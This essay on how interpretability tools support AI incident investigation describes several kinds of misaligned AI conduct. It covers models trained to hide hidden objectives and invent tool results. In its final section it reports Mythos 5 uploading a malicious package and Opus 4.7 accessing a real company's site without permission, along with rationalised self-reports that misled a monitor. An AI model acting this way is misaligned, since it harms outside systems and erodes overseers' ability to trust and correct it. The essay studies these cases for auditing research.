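Even an unreliable description can suggest where to look. During training, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one such conversation, which touched on suicide and mentioned vodka, the model replied in Russian. The mention of vodka was probably not the cause, because the NLA descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed it to champagne. The descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as someone whose first language was really Russian.

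The researchers then looked at five transcripts, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each one, the descriptions referred to the eventual language well before the model wrote anything in it, and hardly ever to other foreign languages. Since the prompts contained little to justify this, the researchers suspected the training data. If somebody had translated prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, the model would have learned to look for small clues to the user's "real" language. They searched the data and found such pairs.

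The descriptions alone could not have settled the matter. They indicated that the activations contained something about Russian, as expected when a model is about to write Russian. The model may have represented the user as a Russian speaker, or it may only have been likely to reply in Russian, with the verbaliser adding the claim about the user. The descriptions might look the same in both cases, and in neither would they show why the model was likely to reply in Russian.

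The faulty training pairs exist whether or not the NLA was right about the model's "fixation", and anyone with access can read them. They would explain why the same fault appeared in five languages, though retraining the model without them would be a stronger test. But only a developer can search the training data, so an outside expert with the released Llama NLA might have formed the same hypothesis without being able to confirm it.

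### Hidden state or paraphrase?

Suppose an agent writes three sentences about why it is allowed to delete a company's backups, then deletes them, and an NLA describes an activation in the second sentence as "building a justification". The model may have already settled on the deletion and been looking for an excuse, much as Järviniemi and colleagues suspected of Mythos 5. That would be an important finding. But the NLA may just be summarising the text, which is a justification, in which case its description would add nothing to the transcript.

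Denamganaï puts a limit on what a description can add. Let $Y$ be whether some claim is true, $Z$ the description, $h$ the activation and $T$ the transcript so far. If the transcript alone settles the claim, then

$$I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;h) \le I(Y;T)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. For such claims, the investigator can do no better with the description than with a careful reading of the transcript, and in practice does much worse. Denamganaï had a language model choose the true account of a conversation from a set that also contained eight slightly altered ones. With the transcript, it closed 92% to 100% of the gap between guessing and a perfect score. With only the NLA description, it closed 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B.

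NLAs could still help establish facts that are unclear from the transcript, such as whether a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer. When Denamganaï tested this, a linear probe found the information in both models' activations, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B, and none of their improvements to the NLA made it better at detecting a hint's influence. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what would have changed an answer. For Denamganaï's two models, however, the probe result suggests that the information was present and the verbaliser left it out.

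*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader test with similarly discouraging results. The researchers collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary use and found their causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because two parameters were called "max" and "min". After the researchers renamed them, it made the mistake in 1 of 30. The researchers also asked AI agents to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. Agents that could consult an NLA, an activation oracle or sparse-autoencoder features did no better than agents with only the transcript. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but explicitly connected them for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. These tools therefore can't replace editing the prompt and rerunning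 the model.

NLAs do better at revealing information that a model represents but leaves out of its output. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to name the native language of people who had written essays in English. It was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the essays. They also gave the model clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it invented a result without disclosing this. Some NLA descriptions of the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". This is close to what an investigator would hope to find, but the results varied too much between training runs for the researchers to compare NLAs with this test.

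### Precautions

The easiest way to check whether "building a justification" is more than a paraphrase is to take more readings, both of the same activation and of its neighbours. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims which recurred across the last ten tokens of a text were more likely to be true. But repetition mainly protects against random errors, because every reading comes from the same verbaliser and shares its biases.

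A matched control passage is more informative. The investigator could have the same model write a justification of similar length and tone for something harmless, such as deleting a temporary file with the owner's permission. If the phrase turns up in 14 of 20 readings of the suspect passage and 13 of 20 of the control, it probably describes this kind of text in general. If it turns up in only 2 of the control readings, the NLA has detected a real difference between the passages, though it may not be the one the investigator has in mind.

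Šekrst and Geld raise this objection to Anthropic's best-known use of NLAs, detecting whether a model represents its situation as a possible test. NLA descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in real use, and less often when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. But a state that represented only the artificial style of the prompts, and not the possibility of a test, would give the same results.

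The investigator should also exclude positions where the text already expresses the same idea, and any later positions, since the model can carry the idea forward. In Anthropic's tests, for example, the NLA measure flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations as showing awareness of a test, and both were about designing evaluations. More interestingly, on seven of 16 evaluations, the measure flagged more than 5% of transcripts although the model never mentioned a test in any of them. Readings from before the justification begins are better evidence, but they are not conclusive, because the model may already represent what it is about to write, as it did with "rabbit".

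A reading that shows no sign of a concept is only weak evidence that the model didn't represent it. In a test where Opus 4.6 could resort to blackmail, the NLA measure detected less awareness than the model openly expressed. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, and even tokens right next to the open statements showed no sign of awareness.

A matching result from a different kind of tool supports an NLA reading more strongly than another reading from the same NLA does. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and used that instead of the tool's result. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for numbers ending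 in 91 were already active while the model processed the question. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. The graph supports the explanation of where 491 came from, but not this conclusion about intent.

In the methotrexate case, if an NLA described the activation at "tablets" as being about weekly dosing, the word "weekly" might have come from the verbaliser rather than the activation. The verbaliser began as a copy of the chatbot's model, so it may have learned the correct schedule from the same training data and added it after detecting methotrexate in the activation. A probe or a lens is much less able to add information, so the investigator should check whether a probe trained on other weekly drugs gives a high score at the same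 position and whether "weekly" ranks high in the lens output. If both are true, the model probably represented the right schedule, and the investigator can test whether strengthening that representation changes "daily" to "weekly".

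## Checking whether the explanation is true

If the investigator strengthens the model's representation of weekly dosing at "tablets", the chatbot may then write "weekly". But strengthening it enough would probably produce "weekly" even for a drug that patients take every day, so this result alone doesn't establish that the model had represented the right schedule all along and that something else outweighed it. An internal explanation should pass several tests before anyone repairs the chatbot, or blames somebody, because of it.

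### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes the computation that produced the output. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers test what should follow if the explanation is faithful. Most of these tests apply to circuits, which are sets of components and connections that supposedly account for some behaviour. A pruned attribution graph is roughly a circuit for one output. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a list of active features is not enough because many behaviours arise from interactions between components across layers.

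Let $M$ be the whole model and $C$ the circuit. Let $F(S)$ be the gap between the scores of "daily" and "weekly" when only the components in $S$ work normally and the researchers have disabled the rest. A good circuit should meet three conditions:

$$F(C) \approx F(M)$$

$$F(C \setminus K) \approx F(M \setminus K) \quad \text{for every } K \subseteq C$$

$$F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) \not\approx F(C \setminus K) \quad \text{for every } v \in C \text{ and some } K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}$$

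The first condition is sufficiency, which means that the circuit alone gives about the same result as the whole model. The second is completeness. If researchers disable the same components in the circuit and in the model, the results of both should change in the same way. If the model's result changes less, the circuit is missing something. The third is minimality, which means that every component makes a difference in at least some circumstances. A circuit of 30 components has about a billion subsets, so researchers check only some of them.

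Many papers call the first condition faithfulness, but a circuit can match the model's output while computing it differently. Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested their graphs separately for what they call mechanistic faithfulness. They made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. The graphs were better at predicting which features influence each other. The predicted influence between two features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of disabling the earlier one. An investigator can therefore use a graph to choose which features to test, but it is not a reliable guide to the size of their effects.

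### What an intervention can show

An investigator can intervene by removing, amplifying, or restoring a feature. To restore a feature, the investigator copies its value from a run in which the chatbot wrote "weekly" into the run in which it wrote "daily".

If amplifying a feature changes the answer, the feature can affect the output. It may still have played no part in the original reply, because the intervention can activate a path that the model was not using. As controls, the investigator can make the same change on a question about a drug that patients do take daily, where it should not produce "weekly", and can shift the activations by the same amount in a random direction.

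Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a random control in an experiment with Claude Opus 4.6. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. As with the rabbit couplet, the researchers steered the model with edited NLA descriptions, this time changing "reward" to "penalty". The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did when steered with a random vector. This is good evidence that the change in meaning affected the answer, and not just the disturbance caused by steering. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

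An intervention is more convincing when it comes with a specific prediction. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6 in "36+59", Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The final 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, which fits their account of separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of the sum. But when they suppressed the features for the 9, the model answered 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2. They advise taking such patterns "with a grain of salt".

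Removing a feature can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a real cause look irrelevant. Suppose "daily" leads "weekly" by 2.5. The wrong leaflet adds 2.0 to the lead, the model's tendency to write "daily" after "tablets" adds another 2.0, and its stored information about methotrexate subtracts 1.5. Removing only the leaflet's influence leaves "daily" ahead by 0.5, and so does removing only the tendency. An investigator who checks only which word scores highest would conclude that neither mattered, although removing both would put "weekly" ahead by 1.5.

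In this example, the investigator could find both causes by measuring the gap between the scores. This is harder if one mechanism is a backup that becomes active only when the main one fails, because the gap may then hardly change. Such backups could be common. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a theoretical result that, for data with a certain hierarchical structure, training spreads predictive power over several components, so the others can compensate if one is lost. Ameisen and colleagues likewise consider necessity too strict a test, because mechanisms often work in parallel.

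Combining removal with restoration can help, because each can find components the other misses. In a chain where every component is needed, removing any one breaks the result, so removal identifies them all, while restoring them one at a time identifies only the last. If two mechanisms are interchangeable, removing one should have no effect, but restoring either should be enough to recover the result.

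### When several explanations fit

More than one explanation may pass these tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's criteria identify a single explanation of a given behaviour. They used networks small enough to check every possibility. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned exclusive-or, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to compute this. For example, a network could test that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could test separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first".

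The researchers listed every circuit in the network and found 85 that still gave the right answers when they removed everything else. They then counted the ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates that matched the neurons' activations. There were 535.8 readings per circuit on average, or about 45,500 explanations in all.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that might carry out the intermediate steps. They counted a match as perfect only if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect as changing the corresponding neurons. 159 matches passed this strict causal test, including some for each algorithm.

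As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Preferring the simplest interpretation did not narrow them to one.

These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may differ. Networks that had to learn several tasks at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four tasks. A language model uses the same neurons for an enormous number of tasks, which gives some hope that it also has fewer. But an explanation of a single output has to fit only one prompt and one word. The investigator can make the test harder by requiring the explanation of "daily" to predict what the chatbot will write when asked about other weekly drugs, or when the patient words her question differently.

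### How much depends on the analyst's choices

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, so researchers search for them with approximate methods, each of which has settings. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much the conclusions depend on those settings. It examined how GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Mahale varied seven choices, including how to disable a component and how to score the result, and took every option from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers were mainly responsible and how many components were involved.

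Two combinations chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) to late layers. The scoring method was the most influential choice, but standardising it still left 59.4% of pairs in disagreement. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and asked only about the layers, disagreement fell to 27%. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed 38% of the time, so the real circuits contain some information, but it is limited.

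The study covers one model and one task. It also gives equal weight to every published option, whereas analysts would probably favour some of them, and over half of the circuits came from a single scoring method. The result shows that an analyst could reach opposite conclusions without doing anything a colleague would call wrong, but because of these limits the 73.2% does not estimate how often two real analysts would disagree.

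Other studies also found that the circuit can change with the settings and prompts used. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), changing two settings on a number-comparison task in a Llama model gave a circuit whose overlap with the typical one was only 0.086 (the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either). In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), a standard method found noticeably different circuits for four sets of 1,000 prompts drawn from the same pool of about 10,000. A modified version was more stable and reproduced the model's behaviour about as well. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers guarantees of stability.

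An investigator who traces a single prompt doesn't have to choose a set of prompts, but still has to choose the method's other settings. More stable results would help two analysts agree, but wouldn't prove them right, because a method can return the same wrong circuit every time.

### Can they all be true?

One reply is that several explanations can be true at once because they describe the model at different levels. For example, "the chatbot relied on the wrong leaflet" need not conflict with a list of the neurons that carried the word "daily" from that leaflet. Méloux and colleagues accept this, so they compared only explanations with the same purpose and level of detail.

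A more pragmatic reply is to judge an explanation by its usefulness. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different quantities but make identical predictions, and they use whichever is convenient. Defenders of one interpretability method have argued similarly. When critics objected that the method's interventions might activate normally dormant pathways, they replied, in part, that its explanations still made it possible to predict and control the model.

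Answering that both explanations are useful works in an investigation as long as they lead to the same action. If one circuit places the leaflet's influence in layer 10 and another in layer 20, the pharmacy chain should fix its search tool either way. But the two explanations of the methotrexate reply compete at the same level. The model either represented the weekly schedule at that moment, represented it weakly, or didn't represent it, and the right repair depends on which is true. An investigator who has to name one cause therefore can't answer that both explanations are useful.

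A sensible rule would be to report only what all the surviving explanations have in common, and to run another experiment if they differ on something that affects the repair. Sometimes this would leave very little to report. Mahale also generated statements for a person affected by a decision, about the part of the input that mattered, and even the simplest version differed in 39.5% of pairs. The circuits did not look like variants of one mechanism either, because their behaviour matched barely more often than chance would predict.

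### Experiments with a planted cause

Researchers can find out how often a method gives the right answer by planting a cause in a model and seeing whether investigators find it. If a court asked for the error rate of an internal explanation, these experiments would be the closest thing available.

The best-known example is the auditing game that Anthropic published in March 2025, which introduced the score-exploiting model that researchers later used to test NLAs. The model's training documents described an invented academic paper listing 52 biases in the systems that score AI answers, and further training taught the model to hide that it was exploiting them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams that did not know the model's objective discovered it. Four teams are too few to estimate an error rate, and the result doesn't show how much the tools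 for examining the model's internals contributed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that earlier successes at this task depended crucially on access to the training data.

In their own version, with AI agents as auditors, an NLA helped agents that could not search the training data, though those agents still failed at least 85% of the time. Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the documents about the invented paper, did well by searching, and the NLA gave them no benefit. The choice of layer also mattered a great deal, as an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the scoring system that connected them.

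In AuditBench, a larger study, Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only use ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second AI to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text.

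No internal tool did as well overall. On the models that were easiest to audit, five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the models trained most strongly against confessing, they made the agent slightly worse. Internal tools did help more in some cases. In one group of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by conversation and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, but it found it in 15 of 16 with each of two prompting tools.

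The problem was partly that the agent used the evidence poorly. For models that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might have done better, so these results depend on both the tool and the agent using it.

A stricter experiment separates what a model's internals reveal from what an auditor could learn by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to explain it falsely, and some learned no explanation. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one internal tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

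When the models gave no explanation, the agent was right 75.0% of the time without tools and 73.3% with circuit tracing. The best internal tool was relevance patching, which estimates how much each part of the input affected the decision, at 79.7%. Asking the models to explain themselves raised accuracy to 81.8% when their explanations were true, higher than with any internal tool, but lowered it slightly, to 73.1%, when they were false.

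Zhong and colleagues also looked at why most of the tools failed. The scores from the gradient-based methods depended strongly on whether a fact was part of the hidden rule. The results from several other tools depended mostly on which fact was being tested, whether or not it mattered to the decision. An investigator of the methotrexate reply could make the same mistake by finding a feature for "weekly" and assuming it influenced the answer.

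How much internal tools help also depends on the planted cause. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor looked for biases planted in clinical models. All three internal tools helped it find racial bias, but one of them, steering, reduced its success at finding age bias.

Planted causes may also be easier to find than natural ones. Training that implants a single habit tends to leave concepts in the activations that are unrelated to the prompt, and an auditor can look for those. In the methotrexate case, the cause may be an ordinary part of the prompt, such as the wrong leaflet. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why the same kinds of tools did not help in their tests on naturally occurring behaviours. An error rate from an auditing game may therefore underestimate the error rate in a real incident.

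### How much a finding is worth

An investigator needs to know how often the agent raises false alarms as well as how often it succeeds. Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. False alarms do happen, as when Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty. The models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

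The likelihood ratio takes both kinds of error into account. It measures how much more probable a piece of evidence $E$ is if a hypothesis $H$ is true than if it is false:

$$LR = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Multiplying the odds before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds afterward.

Suppose a team wants to know how far to trust an attribution graph that shows a weekly-dosing feature outweighed by other influences. It trains 50 copies of the chatbot's model that represent the weekly schedule but have a stronger habit of writing "daily", and 50 that have never learned the schedule. The graphs show the outweighed feature in 35 of the first group and 10 of the second. The likelihood ratio is

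$$\frac{35/50}{10/50} = 3.5$$

If the investigator previously considered the two explanations equally likely, the odds are now 3.5 to 1, or a probability of 78%. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't settle the question. With only 50 copies in each group, the true ratio could plausibly be from about 2 to 6. The probability also depends on how likely the explanation was before this test. If other evidence had made it a one-in-ten possibility, the same graph would raise it to only 28%.

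If a graph and a probe respond to the same misleading feature of the prompt, they will tend to be wrong together, so multiplying the odds once for each finding, as if they were independent, would exaggerate the evidence.

The investigator should also ask what the finding adds to what the transcript already shows. Karvonen and colleagues reviewed four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, including the Russian replies. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The researchers already knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Still, if the behaviour alone suggests an explanation, a matching NLA description is weaker evidence for it than it seems.

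Zhong and colleagues express the same idea as a limit. Let $T$ be everything the investigator has without looking inside (the transcripts, the model's own explanations and the new question), $W$ the internal reading, and $Y$ the model's answer to the new question. The most that $W$ can add to the accuracy of the best possible prediction is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid T)}$$

where $I(Y; W \mid T)$ is the information that $W$ gives about $Y$ beyond what $T$ already gives.

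### When the analyst knows the outcome

Incident investigators almost always know the outcome, so confirmation bias is a serious risk. Suppose a feature is active on "every morning", "with food" and "as directed". An analyst who knows that the chatbot wrote "daily" may label it "daily dosing", while somebody else might choose "instructions to patients". The "daily dosing" label makes the graph seem to explain the error.

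Ordinary practice gives analysts many choices that can affect the explanation. In a graph for a question about Michael Jordan, Ameisen and colleagues grouped several features under his name, including one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". Such grouping is reasonable when exploring a model, but it depends on what the analyst considers relevant. For some interventions, the researchers also chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

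Bias can weaken the evidence even as it helps the analyst find the expected pattern more often. For example, if an analyst who expects an outweighed feature sees one in 45 of the first 50 copies and 25 of the second 50, the likelihood ratio falls from 3.5 to 1.8.

The simplest remedy is blind labelling, in which the person who names the features sees the texts that activate them but not the incident's prompt or the chatbot's reply. The features to be named also include some from unrelated prompts. Blinding takes some care. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), GPT-6 Astra looked for flaws that researchers had planted in the tool it used to query the models. The researchers removed any trace of the planted flaws from the error messages and checked beforehand that flawed models answered in the same form as clean ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues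 chose an auditing model that did not know about the published game.

Stating the hypothesis in advance leaves the analyst less room to reinterpret the results. Mahale set the thresholds before the main run, drafted one abstract for each possible outcome, and kept a dated record of every departure from the plan. An investigator could do the same on a smaller scale. To test the hypothesis that the schedule was outweighed, they could write down beforehand that strengthening its representation should produce "weekly" for at least eight of ten other weekly drugs and none of ten daily ones.

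Negative controls show how often the method produces the same explanation in cases where it cannot be true. The investigator could run the same analysis on a reply in which the chatbot correctly told a patient to take a daily drug every day. If the analysts again find that the model represented a weekly schedule but other influences outweighed it, that finding is weak evidence in the methotrexate case.

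A second team should receive the same tokens and weights but not the first team's graph or labels, and should choose its own settings. If possible, it should also use a different kind of tool, since two teams with the same transcoder would share its gaps. A single team can imitate part of this by repeating the analysis with every defensible combination of settings and reporting how many support its conclusion. Mahale proposes that a provider file a statement with a regulator only if it holds in a large enough share of the combinations, and the loosest threshold considered is 80%. In Mahale's test, the most common statement held in 41% of combinations. If the methotrexate analysis did no better, the investigator should report that the internal cause is unresolved, and the pharmacy chain would have to test repairs to find one that works.

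## What the internals added in real investigations

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the repository programmers use to install most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the model did this "believing it was part of a simulation".

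About six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. Anthropic also acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed when its only evidence was what they had written. It had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and the chain of thought had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation.

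The chain of thought also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript when the chain of thought was included, compared with about half when it was removed.

For the September assessment, the researchers read the reasoning, interrupted the model with questions, resampled edited transcripts and examined activations. They had the weights, the full chain of thought and a working copy of each model, better access than most investigators will have. If examining activations can add much to an investigation, it should have done so here.

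### What questions and re-runs established

The finding of biased reasoning came mainly from questioning the model. Anthropic showed separate instances of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident on its own, without the history. The instances judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly treated new evidence as real in its reasoning in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. In 72% of actions it described the output as part of the simulation, and in the rest it ignored the issue. The model could therefore recognise the evidence when shown each output separately, but it rarely did so during the task.

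The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to uploading the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The share had dropped to roughly 15% by about action 250 of almost 1,900, and it was near zero when the model published the package. It jumped to about 40% later, after the software replaced the model's history with a summary for the second time. A settled belief should not depend so much on whether the model is reading its full history or a summary.

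The answers also depended on who the model was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when the question was described as a private note that the operators would not see. When it admitted possible harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated in 56% of these cases, and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. Anthropic points out that the answers contradicted each other, so they could not all have been honest reports of a belief.

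Resampling showed which information changed the models' actions. Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and an unreleased research model had broken into a system close to its target on the network. The table gives results for these two models and Mythos 5.

| Model and outcome | Edit to the transcript | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
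| Mythos 5 acts outside its test environment | Technical signs that the system is real | about 45% | about 45% |
| Opus 4.7 accesses the real company's site | Record showing an established business | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 accesses the real company's site | Banner forbidding access | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 accesses the real company's site | Operator's note forbidding access | 69% | 0% |
| Research model stops within ten actions | Fictitious company name | 5.5% | 0% |
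| Research model stops within ten actions | Reasoning begins by stating that the company is real | 5.5% | 100% |

The technical signs made Mythos 5 more likely to note that the target might be real (88% of re-runs, up from about 11%), but it acted just as often. This is hard to reconcile with the July explanation, though that explanation was not entirely wrong. The model seems to have stopped only when it was nearly certain that the target was real. When the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

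A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of re-runs when it came immediately before the model's next turn, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The other two models showed the same pattern. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues partly because it has already started.

The edits separate two easily confused explanations for Opus 4.7's behaviour. The behaviour depended on whether the model had permission, while more evidence that the site was real made no difference because the model had already written that it was. The model claimed to be authorised in 75% of answers, but when the researchers asked who had authorised it, it always answered that nobody had. The effect of permission is probably the clearest causal finding in the assessment, and the researchers report no analysis of activations for this model.

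At the end of its transcript, the research model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. When the researchers re-ran the model from that moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases, so the transcript alone could have made its restraint look more reliable than it was. The rate was also sensitive to small changes, rising to 14% when a neutral sentence was inserted into the reasoning.

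How worrying the 5.5% is depends on whether the model's successive decisions are independent. If every stretch of ten actions brought a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance that the model would have stopped after $n$ stretches would be

$$1 - 0.945^n$$

which passes 50% at the thirteenth stretch, or after about 130 actions. If the decisions are strongly correlated, a model that does not stop at first might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

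Another re-run suggested a practical remedy. The research model's original target had shut down automatically partway through the test, making the task impossible. When the instructions included a way to end a broken task without penalty, the model used it every time, within four turns of discovering that the target was gone.

### What the activations added

None of this showed whether Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down, so Anthropic looked for them with NLAs and the template lens (T-lens). The T-lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word in a collection of texts. If an activation resembles the average one before "perhaps", the model may be representing uncertainty even if it writes something else.

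In sentences that described the environment as simulated, the T-lens detected words of uncertainty at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The sentences themselves contained no such words.

The difference is small. Suppose an investigator considers it equally likely that the model had hidden doubts and that it had none, and treats the two percentages as the probability of a positive reading at one position under each hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is

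$$LR = \frac{11.6}{8.2} \approx 1.41$$

and the probability of hidden doubts rises from 50% to

$$\frac{1.41}{1 + 1.41} \approx 59\%$$

Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that a model without doubts would have given positive readings at 8.2% of positions in the same sentences. People often hedge when they write about whether something is genuine, so the activations in such sentences might resemble those before "probably" even if the model had no doubts. If that accounted for half of the difference, the ratio would fall to about 1.17 and the probability to 54%. Measuring more positions could confirm that the two sets of sentences differ, but not that hidden uncertainty is the reason.

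The NLA results look stronger at first. Of 234 actions in which the model explicitly referred to the environment as simulated, 44 (19%) had an NLA description indicating that the environment was real. The count excludes cases where the nearby text contained the word "real" or questioned whether the environment was real, so the NLA was not just repeating those words.

However, "real" has more than one meaning. One description called a cryptocurrency wallet "real, funded, and completely unauthenticated", and another mentioned a real payment page that had just loaded, but a player in a simulated exercise could also call a wallet real because it worked. The word may also have come from the NLA's verbaliser, which normally starts as a copy of the model under investigation. Separate instances of Mythos 5 judged most of the tool outputs to be real when they saw them out of context. A verbaliser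 given an activation about a payment page, without the long history that led the model to call it simulated, might make the same judgement itself.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the same NLA describes things as real when the environment is in fact simulated, though it has plenty of properly isolated exercises it could use to measure this. If the rate there were also 19% of actions, the result would be worthless as evidence of hidden doubt. If it were 5%, the likelihood ratio would be about 3.8, which would raise a 50% prior to 79%. Anthropic also doesn't report changing any of these activations to see whether the model would then stop. Without that test, it is unclear whether any doubt present in the activations influenced what the model did.

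The researchers also used NLAs to look for rationalisation in the model's answers to follow-up questions. They took five readings of each answer and counted a signal as stable if at least three showed rationalisation at ten or more tokens. Of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 described its actions as harmless and its environment as simulated, 103 (4%) met this standard. One NLA description was "building a justification for continuing".

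Anthropic itself offers a benign reading, that the NLA may only be paraphrasing the model's answers. In these answers the model was arguing that the environment was simulated, and it would probably have continued with the task afterward.

The research model's answers provided a partial control. In 225 of 300 answers, the model wrote that it would not proceed against a real target, but in 210 of those it continued anyway, usually on the grounds that the target was simulated. Ten of the 210 had a stable rationalisation signal. The researchers found no reliable signal in answers where the model treated the target as real and stopped.

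This control is weaker than it seems. If it consisted only of the 15 remaining answers to this question, finding no signal would be unsurprising. At the rate of the other group, the chance of seeing none in 15 is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{10}{210}\right)^{15} \approx 48\%$$

The researchers also looked at answers to other questions, so the control group may have been larger. But a larger group would still be a weak control, because a response in which the model stops doesn't need to justify continuing. A better control would be responses in which the model correctly argues that its environment is simulated and then continues. If the NLA described those as rationalisation equally often, the signal would have come from the argument rather than from a motive behind it.

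In the research model's original transcript, the NLA consistently signalled rationalisation at one point, after the model had established that its internet access was real and was still finding reasons to carry on. Otherwise, the researchers found no sign in its activations that it was hiding doubts. This differs from what they found in Mythos 5, but it doesn't show that the research model was sincere, because an NLA often misses what a model represents.

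Anthropic describes the internal evidence on Mythos 5 as inconclusive on its own but "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. That description seems fair, or perhaps slightly generous. The company is somewhat reassured that the activations and the follow-up questions point in the same direction. But without the activations, the assessment would still have found biased reasoning and recklessness, and the contradictory answers would still have cast doubt on the model's sincerity.

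The researchers trust the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most because they have the most experience interpreting them. The July mistake came from taking the model's chain of thought at face value, whereas in September the company compared the model's statements under different conditions. The researchers consider resampling and interpretability less certain because both are sensitive to how they are set up. They are still most confident in results that compare conditions, such as those from the resampling experiments, because an AI grader that is too strict or too lenient should affect both sides about equally.

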